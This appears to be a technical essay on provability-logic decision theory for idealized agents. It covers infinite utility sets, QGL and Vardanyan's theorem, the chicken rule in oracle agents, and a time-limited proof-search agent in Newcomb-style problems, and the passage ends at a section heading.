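If the outcomes are amounts of money with no upper limit, there is no best outcome, so a search that begins with the best one can't start. A set of utilities can also have an upper limit and still have no largest member. For example, 0, 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on all stay below 1, but none is the largest. If the possible utilities are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, together with 0, the search can start at 1 but will never reach 0, because infinitely many larger utilities come first. An agent that can prove only that its actions yield utility 0 would therefore search forever.

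Cutting the formula short no longer works either, because a proof that action 2 yields utility 10 still leaves 11, 12 and infinitely many other utilities to rule out.

In the finite case, the order in which the agent tested the utilities made spurious implications harmless. The oracle agent that tested 0 before 10, by contrast, took the 5. Any list of all the natural numbers puts some number ahead of a larger one, so no reordering can restore this protection.

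### Quantifying over utilities

PA can express the agent's rule as a finite sentence of arithmetic, "There is a utility u such that □(Aᵢ → U()=u), and no action provably leads to a greater utility". But the rule quantifies over u outside the box and uses u inside it, and propositional GL has no variables for numbers. The rule requires predicate provability logic, which adds quantifiers and predicates such as "the utility is u".

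The obvious candidate for such a logic is QGL, which combines the axioms of GL with the rules of ordinary predicate logic. *The Predicate Modal Logic of Provability* (Montagna 1984) showed that QGL lacks most of the properties that make GL useful. PA proves some principles about provability that QGL does not, and some self-referential definitions have no solution in QGL even though the defined sentence occurs only inside a box. The second failure matters more here because the modal method works by solving such definitions.

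Montagna's example uses a predicate with two places. The logician Craig Smoryński later found a simpler one, which Iwata and Kurahashi (2019), in *Fixed-point properties for predicate modal logics*, explain:

p ↔ for every u: □(p → P(u))

We can evaluate it on the line of worlds if we also give each world a set of objects for "every u" to range over. Let world n contain the numbers from n upward, and let P be false in that world only for n+1.

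| World | Numbers in it | P is false of | p |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0, 1, 2, … | 1 | true, since every box is true |
| 1 | 1, 2, 3, … | 2 | false, because at world 0 p is true and P(1) is false |
| 2 | 2, 3, 4, … | 3 | true, because p is false at world 1, and world 0's exception, 1, has dropped out |
| 3 | 3, 4, 5, … | 4 | false, because at world 2 p is true and P(3) is false |

The pattern continues, with p true at the even worlds and false at the odd ones. Smoryński proved that any sentence built from P alone, without p, is true at only finitely many of these worlds or false at only finitely many. No such sentence alternates forever, so none is a solution.

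In the propositional case, the table settles because there are finitely many boxes and each changes at most once. "For every u" stands for infinitely many boxes, and here a new one fails at every second world, so the table never reaches a point after which we could read off a final value.

Some quantified definitions do have solutions. Iwata and Kurahashi call a formula a Σ-formula if it is built from boxed formulas using only "and", "or" and "there is". They prove that a definition has a solution in QGL if it is a Boolean combination of Σ-formulas and formulas that don't mention p. We can put the test "for some utility above 100, PA proves that action i leads to it" into this form. The rule of taking the highest provable utility is not in this form as it stands, because "there is a u such that no greater utility is provable" has a negation inside the "there is". Iwata and Kurahashi left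 open whether any definition outside their class has a solution.

They also give an algorithm that, for any n chosen in advance, computes a solution that is correct at worlds 0 to n. This is enough for a finite problem, because we can choose n large enough for the table to have settled, but we have no such n when there are infinitely many tests.

### Vardanyan's theorem

Vardanyan's theorem, from 1986, rules out the explanation that QGL merely has the wrong axioms. It concerns the quantified modal formulas that are always provable, meaning that PA proves them whichever arithmetical formulas we substitute for their predicates.

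To be in this set, a formula must have a proof for every substitution. Membership is therefore a Π⁰₂ question, which has the form "for every x, is there a y such that …?", where a program can check the last part. Another example is whether a given program halts on every input. Even a program with a halting oracle cannot answer all such questions.

The corresponding question about propositional formulas has the same form, yet Solovay's theorem makes it decidable. *An Escape from Vardanyan's Theorem* (de Almeida Borges and Joosten, 2021) calls this "a little miracle". But Vardanyan and, independently, Vann McGee proved that the set of always-provable quantified formulas is Π⁰₂-complete, which means that deciding membership is as hard as any Π⁰₂ question. No program can even list the members, so no reasonable set of axioms generates them.

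Vardanyan showed that the result holds even for formulas with a single one-place predicate and no box inside another box. The agent's tests are already that simple, since they need only the predicate "the utility is u", a letter for each action, and one layer of boxes. Albert Visser and Maartje de Jonge extended the theorem to most theories of arithmetic, so changing the formal system rarely helps. One exception is PA with the added axiom that PA is inconsistent. There the logic is simple because every boxed formula is true, so it doesn't help an agent that needs to know which implications are provable.

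Vardanyan's theorem shows that no general decision procedure can fill the role GL played, but it doesn't prove that the agent's action is uncomputable. The theorem is about formulas that are provable under every reading of their predicates, while the agent needs only the reading on which the predicate describes what U() returns. A quite different calculation might still answer the agent's particular question.

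### The decidable fragments

Some parts of predicate provability logic remain decidable. De Almeida Borges and Joosten mention that Sergei Artemov and Giorgi Japaridze proved this for formulas with only one variable. But the agent's condition "no greater utility is provable" compares two utilities, and the natural way to write it uses two variables. Rostislav Yavorsky's logic automatically binds any free variable inside a box, which turns "PA proves that action 1 leads to u" into "PA proves that action 1 leads to every u", so the agent could not test one utility at a time.

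QRC₁, the fragment that de Almeida Borges and Joosten developed themselves, looks more promising at first because it allows any number of variables and lets them occur freely inside the modal operator. Its formulas use only "true", predicates, "and", "for every", and the diamond ◇, which means "it is consistent that". Its theorems have the form "ψ follows from φ". De Almeida Borges and Joosten prove that QRC₁ is decidable and that its theorems are exactly the principles of this form that hold in arithmetic. Nedeljković (2026), in *A Sequent Calculus for the Quantified Reflection Calculus QRC1*, proved that the decision problem is NP-complete, so deciding QRC₁ is probably easier than deciding GL, which is PSPACE-complete.

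QRC₁ can't express the agent, however, because it has no negation, implication, disjunction or box. Rewriting the test □(Aᵢ → the utility is u) with a diamond gives "it is not consistent that I take action i and the utility is not u", which needs two negations. The closest test QRC₁ can express is "it is consistent that I take action i and the utility is u". An agent that relied on this would choose actions because it couldn't rule out that they would have good results.

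Self-reference also fails in QRC₁. De Almeida Borges and Joosten show that if ψ follows from φ, then φ has diamonds nested at least as deeply as ψ. Suppose H solved a definition p ↔ F(p) in which p occurs inside a diamond. Then F(H) would follow from H. But F(H) contains H inside a further diamond, so its diamonds are nested more deeply than those of H, which contradicts their result. So no definition of this kind has a solution in QRC₁. The restriction that makes the logic decidable also removes the kind of sentence that could describe a program reasoning about itself.

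### Solutions exist all the same

The agent's action may still be definite. Montagna points out that PA always contains a solution when p occurs only inside boxes, because Gödel's method of constructing self-referential sentences supplies one. Montagna also proved that any two solutions are provably equivalent. However, some of the solutions in PA cannot be expressed in QGL.

An Alignment Forum post, *fixed point theorem in the finite and infinite case*, works through an example with infinitely many sentences. Its Procrastination Bots play the Prisoner's Dilemma. Bot N cooperates with an opponent if PA+N proves that the opponent would cooperate with bot N+1. Whether two bots cooperate thus depends on what is provable about later bots, then about still later ones, without end. The post proves that a solution exists for a simplified version with one number:

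φ(n) ↔ □φ(n+1), for every n

Without the box, this would have two solutions, one in which every φ(n) is true and one in which every φ(n) is false. With the box, there is only one:

1. Self-reference gives a single arithmetical formula φ(n) for which PA proves the equivalence for all n.
2. Suppose PA proves "φ(n) for all n". Then it proves φ(n+1) for each n, so by the equivalence φ(n) is true for each n.
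3. PA can carry out step 2 itself, so it proves "if it is provable that φ(n) holds for all n, then φ(n) holds for all n".
4. By Löb's theorem, PA proves that φ(n) holds for all n.

To prove uniqueness, let φ′ be another solution. If PA proves that φ and φ′ agree on all numbers, then □φ(n+1) and □φ′(n+1) agree for every n, and therefore so do φ(n) and φ′(n). PA proves this conditional, so by Löb's theorem again, PA proves that φ and φ′ agree on all numbers. On the line of worlds, the original bots all cooperate at world 0 and at every later world.

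Both proofs need "for all n" inside the box, which is a stronger condition than having a separate proof for each n. For example, for each number x, PA can prove that x is not the code of a proof of a contradiction by checking x. PA doesn't prove this for all x at once, because that would be a proof of its own consistency. In a finite problem the two conditions are equivalent, since finitely many proofs can be combined into one.

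The Procrastination Bots are easy to analyze because their equations all have the same form, so one argument covers every bot. An agent's infinitely many tests may not share a form, in which case knowing that a unique solution exists doesn't tell us what the agent does.

### No rule that always halts is always right

We can show directly that the difficulty isn't just a weakness of modal logic. Let e be any computer program that needs no input, and suppose there are infinitely many possible worlds, numbered from 1. The agent outputs 0 or 1. In world k, e runs for k steps, and the utility is 1 if e has output the agent's action by then and 0 otherwise. The agent doesn't know which world it is in and assigns probability 2⁻ᵏ to world k.

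Every one of these worlds is computable, and each has only two outcomes. If e outputs b at step t, then action b pays 1 in world t and in every later world, so its expected utility is

2⁻ᵗ + 2⁻⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ + 2⁻⁽ᵗ⁺²⁾ + … = 2¹⁻ᵗ

The other action has expected utility 0. If e never outputs 0 or 1, both actions have expected utility 0. So the best policy is to do whatever e outputs, if it ever outputs anything.

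Suppose some rule always halts and always chooses a best action, and let g(e) be its choice for program e. Then g is computable and defined for every e. By quining, we can write a program e that obtains its own text, computes g(e) and outputs 1−g(e). This program halts because the rule does. The best action is then e's output, 1−g(e), but the rule chose g(e). So there is no such rule.

The argument applies to any rule that a computer can run and that always halts, whether it is a modal calculation, a proof search or something else. A rule that runs e and waits for its output is never wrong, but it never halts if e produces no output. The argument concerns a single rule for all programs e, because for any one e, one of the trivial programs "return 0" and "return 1" is right.

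The program e resembles the evil problems of the finite case, which also compute what some agent would do and reward the opposite. But for provably extensional problems with finitely many outcomes, there is a rule that always halts and is always right. For each action i, it substitutes "always take action i" for the agent and evaluates the resulting closed formulas on the line of worlds to find the outcome. It then picks the action with the best outcome. An evil problem defeats the modal agent it was built around, but not this calculation. In the infinite case, every calculation that always halts has a program e that defeats it.

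However, the rule may lose very little utility when it is defeated. Program e has to run the rule before contradicting it, so if the rule takes s steps, e's output comes after step s and the mistake loses at most 2⁻ˢ. A rule that runs e for s steps, copies any output produced by then and otherwise guesses also loses at most 2⁻ˢ, whatever e is. The agent can therefore easily get close to optimal, and closer with more time, although exact optimality is impossible here.

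### Two outcomes can be too many

Having finitely many outcomes doesn't guarantee that a program can find the best action. Suppose there are two actions and two possible outcomes, with utilities 1 and 0. Action 1 yields utility 1 if program e halts, action 2 yields utility 1 if e never halts, and the utility is otherwise 0. A rule that halted and chose correctly for every e would solve the halting problem, so no such rule exists.

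We can write this problem in the notation of the modal method if we add a letter H for "e halts". The better outcome occurs when the agent takes action 1 and H is true, or takes action 2 and H is false. The fixed-point theorem still holds with such extra letters, as a comment on *A primer on provability logic* proves for several formulas at once. But the solution may then contain H, and the line of worlds assigns no value to H. GL can prove how the agent's action depends on whether e halts, but not whether e halts.

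The modal method therefore needs a finite list of outcomes, and each outcome must also be a formula of the actions, with no unanswered question left in it. In the halting problem just described, the unanswered question is inside a single world, whose payoff can't be computed without an oracle. In the g(e) argument, every world is computable, and the question of whether e ever produces an output arises only when the agent adds up infinitely many worlds. Demski's proposed prior over all programs also requires an infinite sum, so the conclusion that the modal method fails there is sound, but the stated reason, that there are no longer finitely many outcomes, is incomplete.

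### When infinitely many outcomes do no harm

A deterministic world program whose result depends only on the agent's action can return no more distinct utilities than there are actions. In the 5-and-10 problem, U() will return 5 or 10, even though the programming language may allow it to return any natural number. Someone who knows the utility f(i) of each action i can list those utilities from best to worst and apply the modal method to the list.

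This works only if PA proves Aᵢ → U()=f(i) for each action and someone finds the values f(i). If the world program only runs its agent, we can find these values by replacing each call to A() with a constant and running the result, provided that it halts. But this requires marking which parts of the world are the agent, and the point of using logical implication was to avoid that. The list also applies to only one world, so an agent program meant for many worlds can't have it built in and would have to work it out for each one.

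The g(e) problem has two actions and therefore only two expected utilities, so a finite list exists there too, but no program can always produce it.

Another fix is to give up some precision. If all utilities lie between 0 and 1, we can divide this range into n bands of width 1/n and treat "the utility is in band j" as an outcome, with the highest band as the best. With m actions, we again need mn tests, which is 2,000 for two actions and a precision of one thousandth.

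If PA proves which band the best action's utility lies in, the agent gets a utility in that band or a higher one, by the same guarantee as in the finite case. The agent therefore loses at most the width of one band, which is 1/n.

Eight bands are enough to make the g(e) problem harmless. If e outputs an action at step 1, 2, 3 or 4, that action has expected utility 1, 1/2, 1/4 or 1/8, respectively. If e outputs an action later or not at all, both actions have expected utility below 1/8 and fall into the lowest band. Running e for four steps therefore determines the bands of both actions. A program that first has to simulate the whole agent takes more than four steps, so the agent loses less than 1/8 by choosing the wrong action.

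Bands require a known upper and lower limit on utility. We could squeeze an unlimited range between 0 and 1, for example by replacing each utility u with u/(1+u). This preserves the order of the utilities, but with a thousand bands, every utility from 999 upward lands in the top one. The agent would then treat 999 and a billion as equally good. If the agent averages over several worlds, squeezing the utilities can also change which action has the highest average.

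The condition that PA must prove which band a utility lies in can be hard to meet. Let e be a program that searches for a contradiction in PA. Action 1 pays 1/2 in world k if e has not halted within k steps, and 0 if it has. Action 2 always pays 0. World k again has probability 2⁻ᵏ. If e halted at step t, action 1 would have expected utility 1/2 − 2⁻ᵗ. PA is consistent, so e never halts and action 1's expected utility is exactly 1/2.

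If the range is cut into four bands, 1/2 is the bottom of the third. Action 1 belongs in the third band, but to prove this PA would have to prove its own consistency. For each k, PA proves that action 1 gives utility 1/2 in world k, but it doesn't prove this for all k together, so it can't exclude the second band. In the modal calculation, the agent's choice switches between the two actions at worlds 0 to 3 and then settles on action 2, the only action for which PA proves a band. The agent receives 0 and so loses 1/2, twice the maximum loss that four bands were supposed to guarantee.

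Overlapping bands avoid this problem. If each band has width 2/n and a new band starts every 1/n, then any utility we can calculate to within 1/(2n) provably lies inside at least one band, even if it is exactly on the edge of another. The guaranteed bound on the loss rises to 2/n. The argument for the guarantee still works when bands overlap, because it uses only the soundness of PA and the order of the tests. In the example, PA proves that action 1 is in the band from 1/4 to 3/4, and the agent takes action 1.

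This version requires a way of approximating each action's expected utility with a known margin of error. Here we can run the first K worlds and ignore the rest, whose total probability is 2⁻ᴷ. But this relies on every world program halting, and a prior over all programs includes many that never do. If one of the first K worlds runs forever, the calculation never finishes, and in general no program can identify in advance which worlds to leave out.

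## What a halting oracle can still do

A halting oracle could identify those worlds. It also removes much of the difficulty that infinitely many outcomes cause. To find out whether S proves A()=a → U()=u for some utility u, an agent can write a program that searches the proofs in S and halts at the first theorem of this form, then ask the oracle whether the program halts. This one question covers every utility. If the answer is yes, the agent runs the program and reads off u.

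The theorem it finds may still be a spurious implication. The modal method made such implications harmless by testing the best outcome first, which is impossible when there is no best outcome. The chicken rule doesn't need a best outcome, so it still works.

### The agent of 2011

The agent in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, which Slepnev and Nesov designed together, has three steps:

1. If S proves A()≠a for some action a, return a at once.
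2. For each action a, find a utility u such that S proves A()=a → U()=u. If some action has no such u, give up.
3. Return the action with the highest utility found in step 2.

Step 1 is the chicken rule, or "playing chicken with the universe". Nesov formulated it in April 2011 for agents without an oracle. When Slepnev posted a thought experiment about oracles later that year, Nesov noticed that the rule gave a much cleaner result in that setting.

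The oracle can't answer every question about programs that call it, and A() is one of them. But the agent only asks whether an ordinary search through proofs will halt. The proofs are about A(), so S needs some assumption about how the oracle behaves. Slepnev thought S needed only the weak assumption that the oracle always gives the same answer to the same question.

In Newcomb's problem, S proves a utility of 1,000,000 for action 1 and 1,000 for action 2. Suppose S also proved a different utility for action 1, such as A()=1 → U()=42. U() can't return both 42 and 1,000,000, so S would prove A()≠1. The chicken rule would then make the agent take an action that S proves it does not take, and S would be unsound. So if S is sound, each action has exactly one provable utility. The agent finds these two utilities regardless of its search order and takes only the closed box.

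The argument works with any other number in place of 42, so it doesn't matter how many utilities are possible. It applies in every world where S has an honest proof for each action, including the 5-and-10 problem. S can't carry out the whole argument itself, because the argument relies on S being sound.

Slepnev first wrote that a second provable utility would make S inconsistent, and a reader corrected this to "unsound". S can be consistent but unsound, for example if it is PA with the added false axiom that PA is inconsistent. This S proves that everything is provable in S, and hence that the chicken rule makes the agent take whichever action it checks first. If there are two actions, S therefore proves that the agent does not take the second one it checks. The chicken rule then makes the agent take that action, regardless of either action's utility.

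### What the first test decides

Benson-Tilsen worked out what an oracle agent does without a separate chicken rule. Like the oracle agent that took the 5, his agent goes through a fixed list of possible utilities for each action and records the first one that PA proves the action implies. It then takes the action with the highest recorded utility, choosing the higher-numbered action if two tie. He assumes that the outcome depends only on the action and that PA proves the correct implication for each action, so every search ends even if the lists are infinite.

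For each action, the agent records either the true utility or the first one it tests. PA proves that taking the action implies the true utility, so the search stops there at the latest. It stops sooner only if PA also proves that taking the action implies a false utility. PA then proves that the agent does not take the action, and so proves every implication from that action, which means the first test succeeds.

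With two actions, this leads to a simple rule. The agent takes the worse action exactly when that action's true utility and its first tested utility both beat the first utility tested for the better action. Here is a case where that happens:

| | True utility | First utility tested |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Action 1 | 100 | 0 |
| Action 2 | 5 | 1 |

1. Suppose PA proves A()≠1. Then the test of utility 0 for action 1 succeeds, and the agent records 0.
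2. For action 2 the agent records either 5 or 1, and both are more than 0.
3. So the agent takes action 2, which means that A()≠1.
4. PA can carry out this reasoning, so it proves "if A()≠1 is provable, then A()≠1". By Löb's theorem, it proves A()≠1.

The agent gets 5 instead of 100. The argument doesn't depend on the figure of 100, so the agent would also pass up a billion.

Starting the search at a higher utility only moves the problem to higher utilities. Suppose the agent tests 1,000 first for both actions, and action 1 yields 3,000 while action 2 yields 2,000. If PA proves A()≠1, the agent records 1,000 for action 1 and at least 1,000 for action 2, so it takes action 2, which wins ties. By Löb's theorem again, PA does prove A()≠1, and the agent gets 1,000 less utility than action 1 would have yielded.

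Benson-Tilsen concludes that the agent is sure to choose well only if its first test for every action is the best possible outcome. (The one exception is that, with finitely many outcomes, the action that wins all ties can safely start one place below the best.) If utilities have no upper limit, the first test has to be a formal symbol ∞ that counts as greater than every number. No world returns ∞, so PA proves A()=a → U()=∞ only if it proves A()≠a. Testing for ∞ therefore tests whether PA proves that the agent does not take a. If PA proved this for any action, the agent would record ∞ and take an action that PA proves it does not take. Starting the search at ∞ is thus a way of implementing the chicken rule.

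### Does every good agent play chicken?

In a later forum post, which he said made the paper obsolete, Benson-Tilsen dropped the fixed search order and let the agent use the oracle's answers in any way. The agent may ask only questions of the form "does PA prove A()=a → U()=u?". The utilities are natural numbers with no upper limit, and the world is "transparent", meaning that for each action PA proves at least one such implication. For each action, the oracle therefore answers yes for exactly one utility, or for every utility if PA proves that the agent does not take the action. The agent must halt on every combination of answers that fits this description.

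He proved that if such an agent gets the best available outcome in every world that simply assigns a utility to each action, it plays chicken with every action in turn and then takes the one with the highest provable utility. The order in which it checks the actions may depend on the utilities it has already found.

To see why, suppose there are two actions and every answer is yes for both. The agent has to return one of them, so call that one action 1. Now change the answers for action 1 so that only its true utility gets a yes, and leave every answer for action 2 at yes.

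If the agent still returns action 1, it avoids action 2 even in a world where action 2 has higher utility. Whenever PA proves A()≠2, the agent faces one of these two sets of answers, and it takes action 1 in both. PA can prove this, so by Löb's theorem PA proves A()≠2. This argument doesn't depend on the utility of action 2.

If the agent returns action 2 instead, in both situations it takes an action that PA proves it does not take, as the chicken rule requires. Löb's theorem and the soundness of PA then imply that neither action gets a "yes" for every utility. The agent sees one utility for each action, and an optimal agent takes the action with the higher utility.

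Benson-Tilsen had doubts about two of the assumptions. An agent might run forever on some combination of answers that never comes up, and still choose well in every simple world. The theorem doesn't cover such an agent, and he did not know whether one exists. Transparency also excludes most worlds containing other agents with oracles, which he considered the most interesting worlds. If PA were inconsistent, another agent's oracle would answer yes to everything. PA can't rule this out, so in general it can't prove what the other agent will do.

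This causes trouble even between near-identical agents. Suppose two agents, X and Y, play a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator gets 0. Both are the 2011 agent, except that X applies the chicken rule to defection first and Y applies it to cooperation first. If PA were inconsistent, X would defect and Y would cooperate. So the only utility PA could prove for X's defecting is 3, and the only one for Y's cooperating is 0. If X found a utility for both of its actions, it would defect. Since PA is sound, X would then actually get 3, so Y would have to cooperate. But Y would never choose an action with a provable utility of 0 when it would get at least 1 by defecting. So X can't find both utilities and gives up in step 2, although it would have cooperated with an exact copy of itself.

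### The objection from self-knowledge

The chicken rule works by making the agent unpredictable to its own formal system. Benson-Tilsen complains that the agent seems to be "deliberately sabotaging its own self-knowledge". It is also unclear whether an agent that could edit its own source code would keep the rule. He takes his results as small evidence that the sabotage may be unavoidable for agents that know every logical consequence of their beliefs, and as a reason to study agents that don't.

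A reader of the 2011 post proposed dropping the rule and having the agent ignore any action that S proves it does not take. The reply was that S's proofs would then determine the decision. If S proves A()=1, such an agent takes action 1 because of that proof, when it should be comparing action 1 with the alternatives.

A fair defence of the rule is that S never proves A()≠a, so the assumption A()=a is consistent with S for every action a, and S can derive a coherent set of consequences from each assumption. Those consequences can still be wrong, as in the three-outcome problem on which modal UDT fails.

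The rule also protects the agent only from proofs in S. *Two Issues with Playing Chicken with the Universe* describes an agent in the 5-and-10 problem that pictures a number only when it is about to choose it. Someone with scans of its brain could show that it will choose 5. That prediction comes from observing the agent, so a rule about what S proves from source code doesn't prevent it.

Agents that use probabilities need a different version of the rule. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* describes the usual one, epsilon exploration, in which the agent takes every action with some small probability ε so that it has evidence about all of them. An agent that makes many decisions this way will eventually take a disastrous action on purpose. According to the post, a larger problem is that the agent can now take any given action in two ways, by choosing it or by exploring.

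### Where one oracle is not enough

Step 3 of the 2011 agent compares utilities, which is easy for whole numbers and fractions. *Rational vs. real utilities in the cousin_it-Nesov model of UDT* (2012) pointed out that real numbers can't always be compared, because even with a halting oracle there is no general way to decide whether two of them are equal. Real numbers also have no standard written form, so a description that S finds may be useless for comparison. For example, "3 if A()=1, and 7 otherwise" is a valid description of a number. If action 1 yields utility 3, S can prove that action 1 yields the number described, but the agent can't tell whether that number is 3 or 7 until it knows what it will do.

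The post's remedy is to search for lower-bound theorems, A()=a → U()≥u, in which u is a fraction in standard form. Fractions are easy to compare, but each action now has infinitely many non-spurious theorems. If action 1 yields utility π, S proves lower bounds of 3, 3.1, 3.14, 3.141 and so on. No bound is the highest, because π is irrational and there is always a closer fraction below it. An agent that had to find the highest provable bound before acting would search forever.

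Without the chicken rule, the search for the highest bound never ends, even when all utilities are whole numbers. Suppose an agent counts upward from 0 for each action, asks the oracle at each number whether S proves any greater lower bound, and stops when the answer is no. If S proves that this agent never returns an action, then A()=a is provably false for every action a, so S proves every lower bound for every action. The agent then counts forever and never returns an action. S proves this implication, so by Löb's theorem S proves that the agent never returns an action. Since S is sound, the agent runs forever in every world, even in the 5-and-10 problem. A stronger oracle would let the agent detect the endless count and report an error, but by the same argument it would then always report an error.

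With the chicken rule in place, the agent can compare two actions without knowing the highest bound for either. If action 1 gives utility π and action 2 gives utility 3, the agent only needs to find that S proves a lower bound of 3.1 for action 1 and not for action 2. It can go through all the fractions, asking the oracle whether S proves each one as a lower bound for each action. It will eventually reach a fraction that separates the two actions if their bounds approach different limits, but it may never find one if the limits are equal.

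Even with a halting oracle, a program cannot recognize every tie. Let e be any program that takes a whole number as input. Suppose action 2 has utility 1/3, and the utility of action 1 is the sum of 1/4ⁿ over all n ≥ 1 on which e halts. Since 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + … = 1/3, the actions tie exactly when e halts on every n ≥ 1, and no program with a halting oracle can decide that for every e.

The same holds when both utilities come from programs. Coskey, Hamkins and Miller (2011), in *The hierarchy of equivalence relations on the natural numbers under computable reducibility*, give the general fact that it is a Π⁰₂-complete question whether two programs list the same set of numbers. If an action pays 1/4ⁿ for each n that its program lists, two actions tie exactly when their sets are the same. (Powers of 1/2 would not work, because the set containing only 1 and the set containing 2, 3, 4 and so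 on would both pay 1/2.)

No rule that uses one halting oracle and always halts can choose correctly between every two such actions, even though either choice is correct when they tie. In some cases the agent can choose correctly without recognizing a tie. In the example with 1/3, it can take action 2, which is never worse. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, say that choosing between tied actions is easy and that the difficulty is in finding out whether there is a tie.

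The proof repeats the g(e) argument one oracle higher. Suppose there were such a rule. By a standard result, an ordinary program can approximate anything computable with a halting oracle by making a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right answer. We can therefore use quining to build a world that keeps guessing which action the rule chooses in that same world. Both utilities start at 0. Whenever the current guess is action 1 and action 2 isn't already ahead, the world raises the utility of action 2 above that of action 1. It does the reverse when the guess is action 2. The first raise creates a lead of 1/2, the next a lead of 1/4, and so on, so neither utility ever exceeds 1. The guesses eventually settle on the rule's actual choice, and from then on the other action has the higher utility.

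An agent that must be exactly right therefore needs a stronger oracle, one that also answers halting questions about programs that use the ordinary oracle. Leike and Hutter prove a general version of this for AIXI and related agents. If the value of each action is computable at one level of the hierarchy of oracles, an exactly optimal choice needs at most one more level. They also show that some environments require the extra level, at least if the agent must always break ties in favour of a particular action.

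But an agent needs no extra level to choose an action within a fixed margin ε of the best. It calculates each action's value to within ε/2 and takes the action with the highest result. It may take the worse of two actions, but only when their values differ by less than ε. An agent with one oracle can do this when the values are limits of provable lower bounds, provided the limits are finite and the agent uses the chicken rule. To choose between an action with value π and one with value 3, it needs only the first decimal place.

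Leike and Hutter argue that any ideal of a perfect agent should be "limit computable", because otherwise it would be useless as a guide to practical research. An agent is limit computable if an ordinary program can make successive guesses about its choices that eventually settle on the right ones. A nearly optimal agent with one halting oracle meets this standard, but in general nobody can tell when the guesses have stopped changing.

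## The time-limited search, step by step

An agent that can't tell whether its guesses have settled can still stop at a set moment and act on the guess it has. The time-limited agent does this without an oracle. It searches for proofs for T steps, records every theorem it finds of the form A()=a → U()≥u, and takes the action with the highest recorded bound:

```
def A():
    record = {}                     # highest bound proved for each action
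    for proof in proofs_in_S():     # every proof in S, shortest first
        if steps_taken() >= T:
            break
        if proof ends in "A()=a → U()≥u", with u a fraction in lowest terms:
            if a not in record or u > record[a]:
                record[a] = u
    if record is empty:
        return 1                    # default action
    return the action with the largest record (in a tie, the lowest-numbered)
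```

The function `proofs_in_S()` goes through all strings of symbols in order of length and passes on those that are valid proofs.

T counts computing steps rather than seconds because U() may call A() several times, and every call has to return the same value. If a clock ended the search, one call might get further than another and return a different action. The default action has to be fixed for the same reason. When a reader asked what the agent in *What a reduction of “could” could look like* would do if it found no proofs, Slepnev suggested a random action, or just zero. In Newcomb's problem, a random default could make the predictor's simulation return a different action from the one the agent takes.

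T also needs a short description, such as 10^1000, because every theorem about A() contains the text of A(), which includes T. If T were written out as a row of 10^1000 strokes, the agent would run out of time before it could state any theorem about itself.

The program always halts, even in a world that contains several copies of it. The reader who asked about missing proofs had first worried that two copies in a Prisoner's Dilemma would call each other forever. Slepnev replied that the agent only searches through proofs about the world program, without ever running it, and stops at the limit.

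### The record in Newcomb's problem

The two honest derivations in Newcomb's problem give 1,000,000 for taking the closed box alone (action 1) and 1,000 for taking both boxes (action 2). Each equation U()=u also gives the bound U()≥u. Suppose the proof about taking both boxes is slightly shorter, so that the search finds it first. The record then develops like this:

| Moment | Bound for action 1 | Bound for action 2 | Action if T fell here | Payoff |
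| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | none | none | 1, by default | 1,000,000 |
| After the first honest proof | none | 1,000 | 2 | 1,000 |
| After both honest proofs | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000,000 |

After that, the search turns up weaker bounds, such as 999,999 for action 1, which change nothing.

As the agent gets more time to search, its payoff first falls and then rises. It starts high because an agent that doesn't search at all gets the million through a lucky default. The highest bound in the record never falls.

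### At least the highest proven utility

Let u be the highest bound in the record, and a the action that the agent takes because of it. If S is sound, the agent receives at least u:

1. S proves A()=a → U()≥u, since the agent found the proof.
2. The agent takes a, so A()=a is true.
3. S is sound, so the implication is true as well, and therefore U()≥u.

The agent makes the theorem's premise true by acting on the theorem. Slepnev gave this argument for exact utilities in 2010, warning that it was "very weird" and that people might want to read it more than once. *Rational vs. real utilities in the cousin_it-Nesov model of UDT* applies the argument to lower bounds.

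The guarantee covers only the theorem the agent acts on. Suppose the record shows 5 for action 1 and 1,000 for action 2. The agent takes action 2 and gets at least 1,000. But it would not necessarily have got 5 by taking action 1, as a reader of the 2010 post pointed out, because the theorem about action 1 may be spurious.

If the world program halts, S only needs to be consistent, provided that it can verify finished computations, as PA can. Suppose the agent took a and U() returned v, with v less than u. S could prove A()=a from the steps of the agent's run, and then U()≥u from the recorded theorem. It could also prove U()=v from the steps of the world program's run. Since v is less than u, S would be inconsistent.

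This is an advantage over the 2011 oracle agent, which ignores the payoffs if S is PA plus the false axiom that PA is inconsistent. The time-limited agent can use the same S in Newcomb's problem and still get the million dollars.

The condition that the world program halts is necessary, as this world shows:

```
def U():
    if A() == 2: return 10
    search for a contradiction in PA
    return 100                      # once the search finds one
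```

With the same false axiom, S proves that action 1 yields 100. The agent takes action 1, and U() then searches forever for a contradiction that doesn't exist. With PA alone, the agent can't prove such a bound for action 1, so it takes the 10.

### When the choice is optimal

The guarantee that the agent receives at least the utility it has proved is weak if it has proved only low bounds. The choice is optimal under two further conditions. First, the utility must depend only on the action, so that each action a brings a definite utility f(a). Second, the search must find the honest proof of A()=b → U()≥f(b), for a best action b, before time runs out. The highest bound in the record is then at least f(b), so the agent receives at least f(b), and no action brings more.

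The agent needs no theorem about any other action. The oracle agent of 2011 gives up if S proves no utility for one of its actions, even a bad one. The time-limited agent can ignore such an action, and loses nothing unless that action was the best. There could even be infinitely many actions, since a search of T steps produces theorems about only finitely many.

The bound for b doesn't have to be exact either. If the search proves that b yields at least f(b)−δ, the agent loses at most δ. Suppose action 1 yields π and action 2 yields 3.14. If the search has proved a lower bound of 3.14 for action 2 but only 3.1 for action 1, the agent takes action 2 and loses about 0.0016.

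A reader of the January 2012 post, citing Zeno, objected that the bounds for the better action might approach 100 without reaching it, so that the agent would choose a worse action however long it searched. But if the worse action yields 99, the better one only needs a bound above 99. The agent goes through all proofs in S, so it eventually finds such a bound if S proves one. The reader accepted this answer.

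The search has to go through all proofs, not just a selection of true statements. A comment on the 2010 post illustrates why with an agent that asks a function how probable various implications are. Action 1 actually yields 1,000 and action 2 yields 5, but a malicious function assigns 99% to both "action 1 yields 1" and "action 2 yields 5". The agent therefore takes action 2 and gets 5. Both implications are then true, the first because its premise is false, so checking whether the function's statements are true wouldn't expose the problem. Slepnev concluded that "the truth vs provability distinction is actually the heart of decision theory". A full search can't make this mistake for long, because a proof that action 1 yields 1,000 exists and has a definite place in the list.

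### How the search plays chicken

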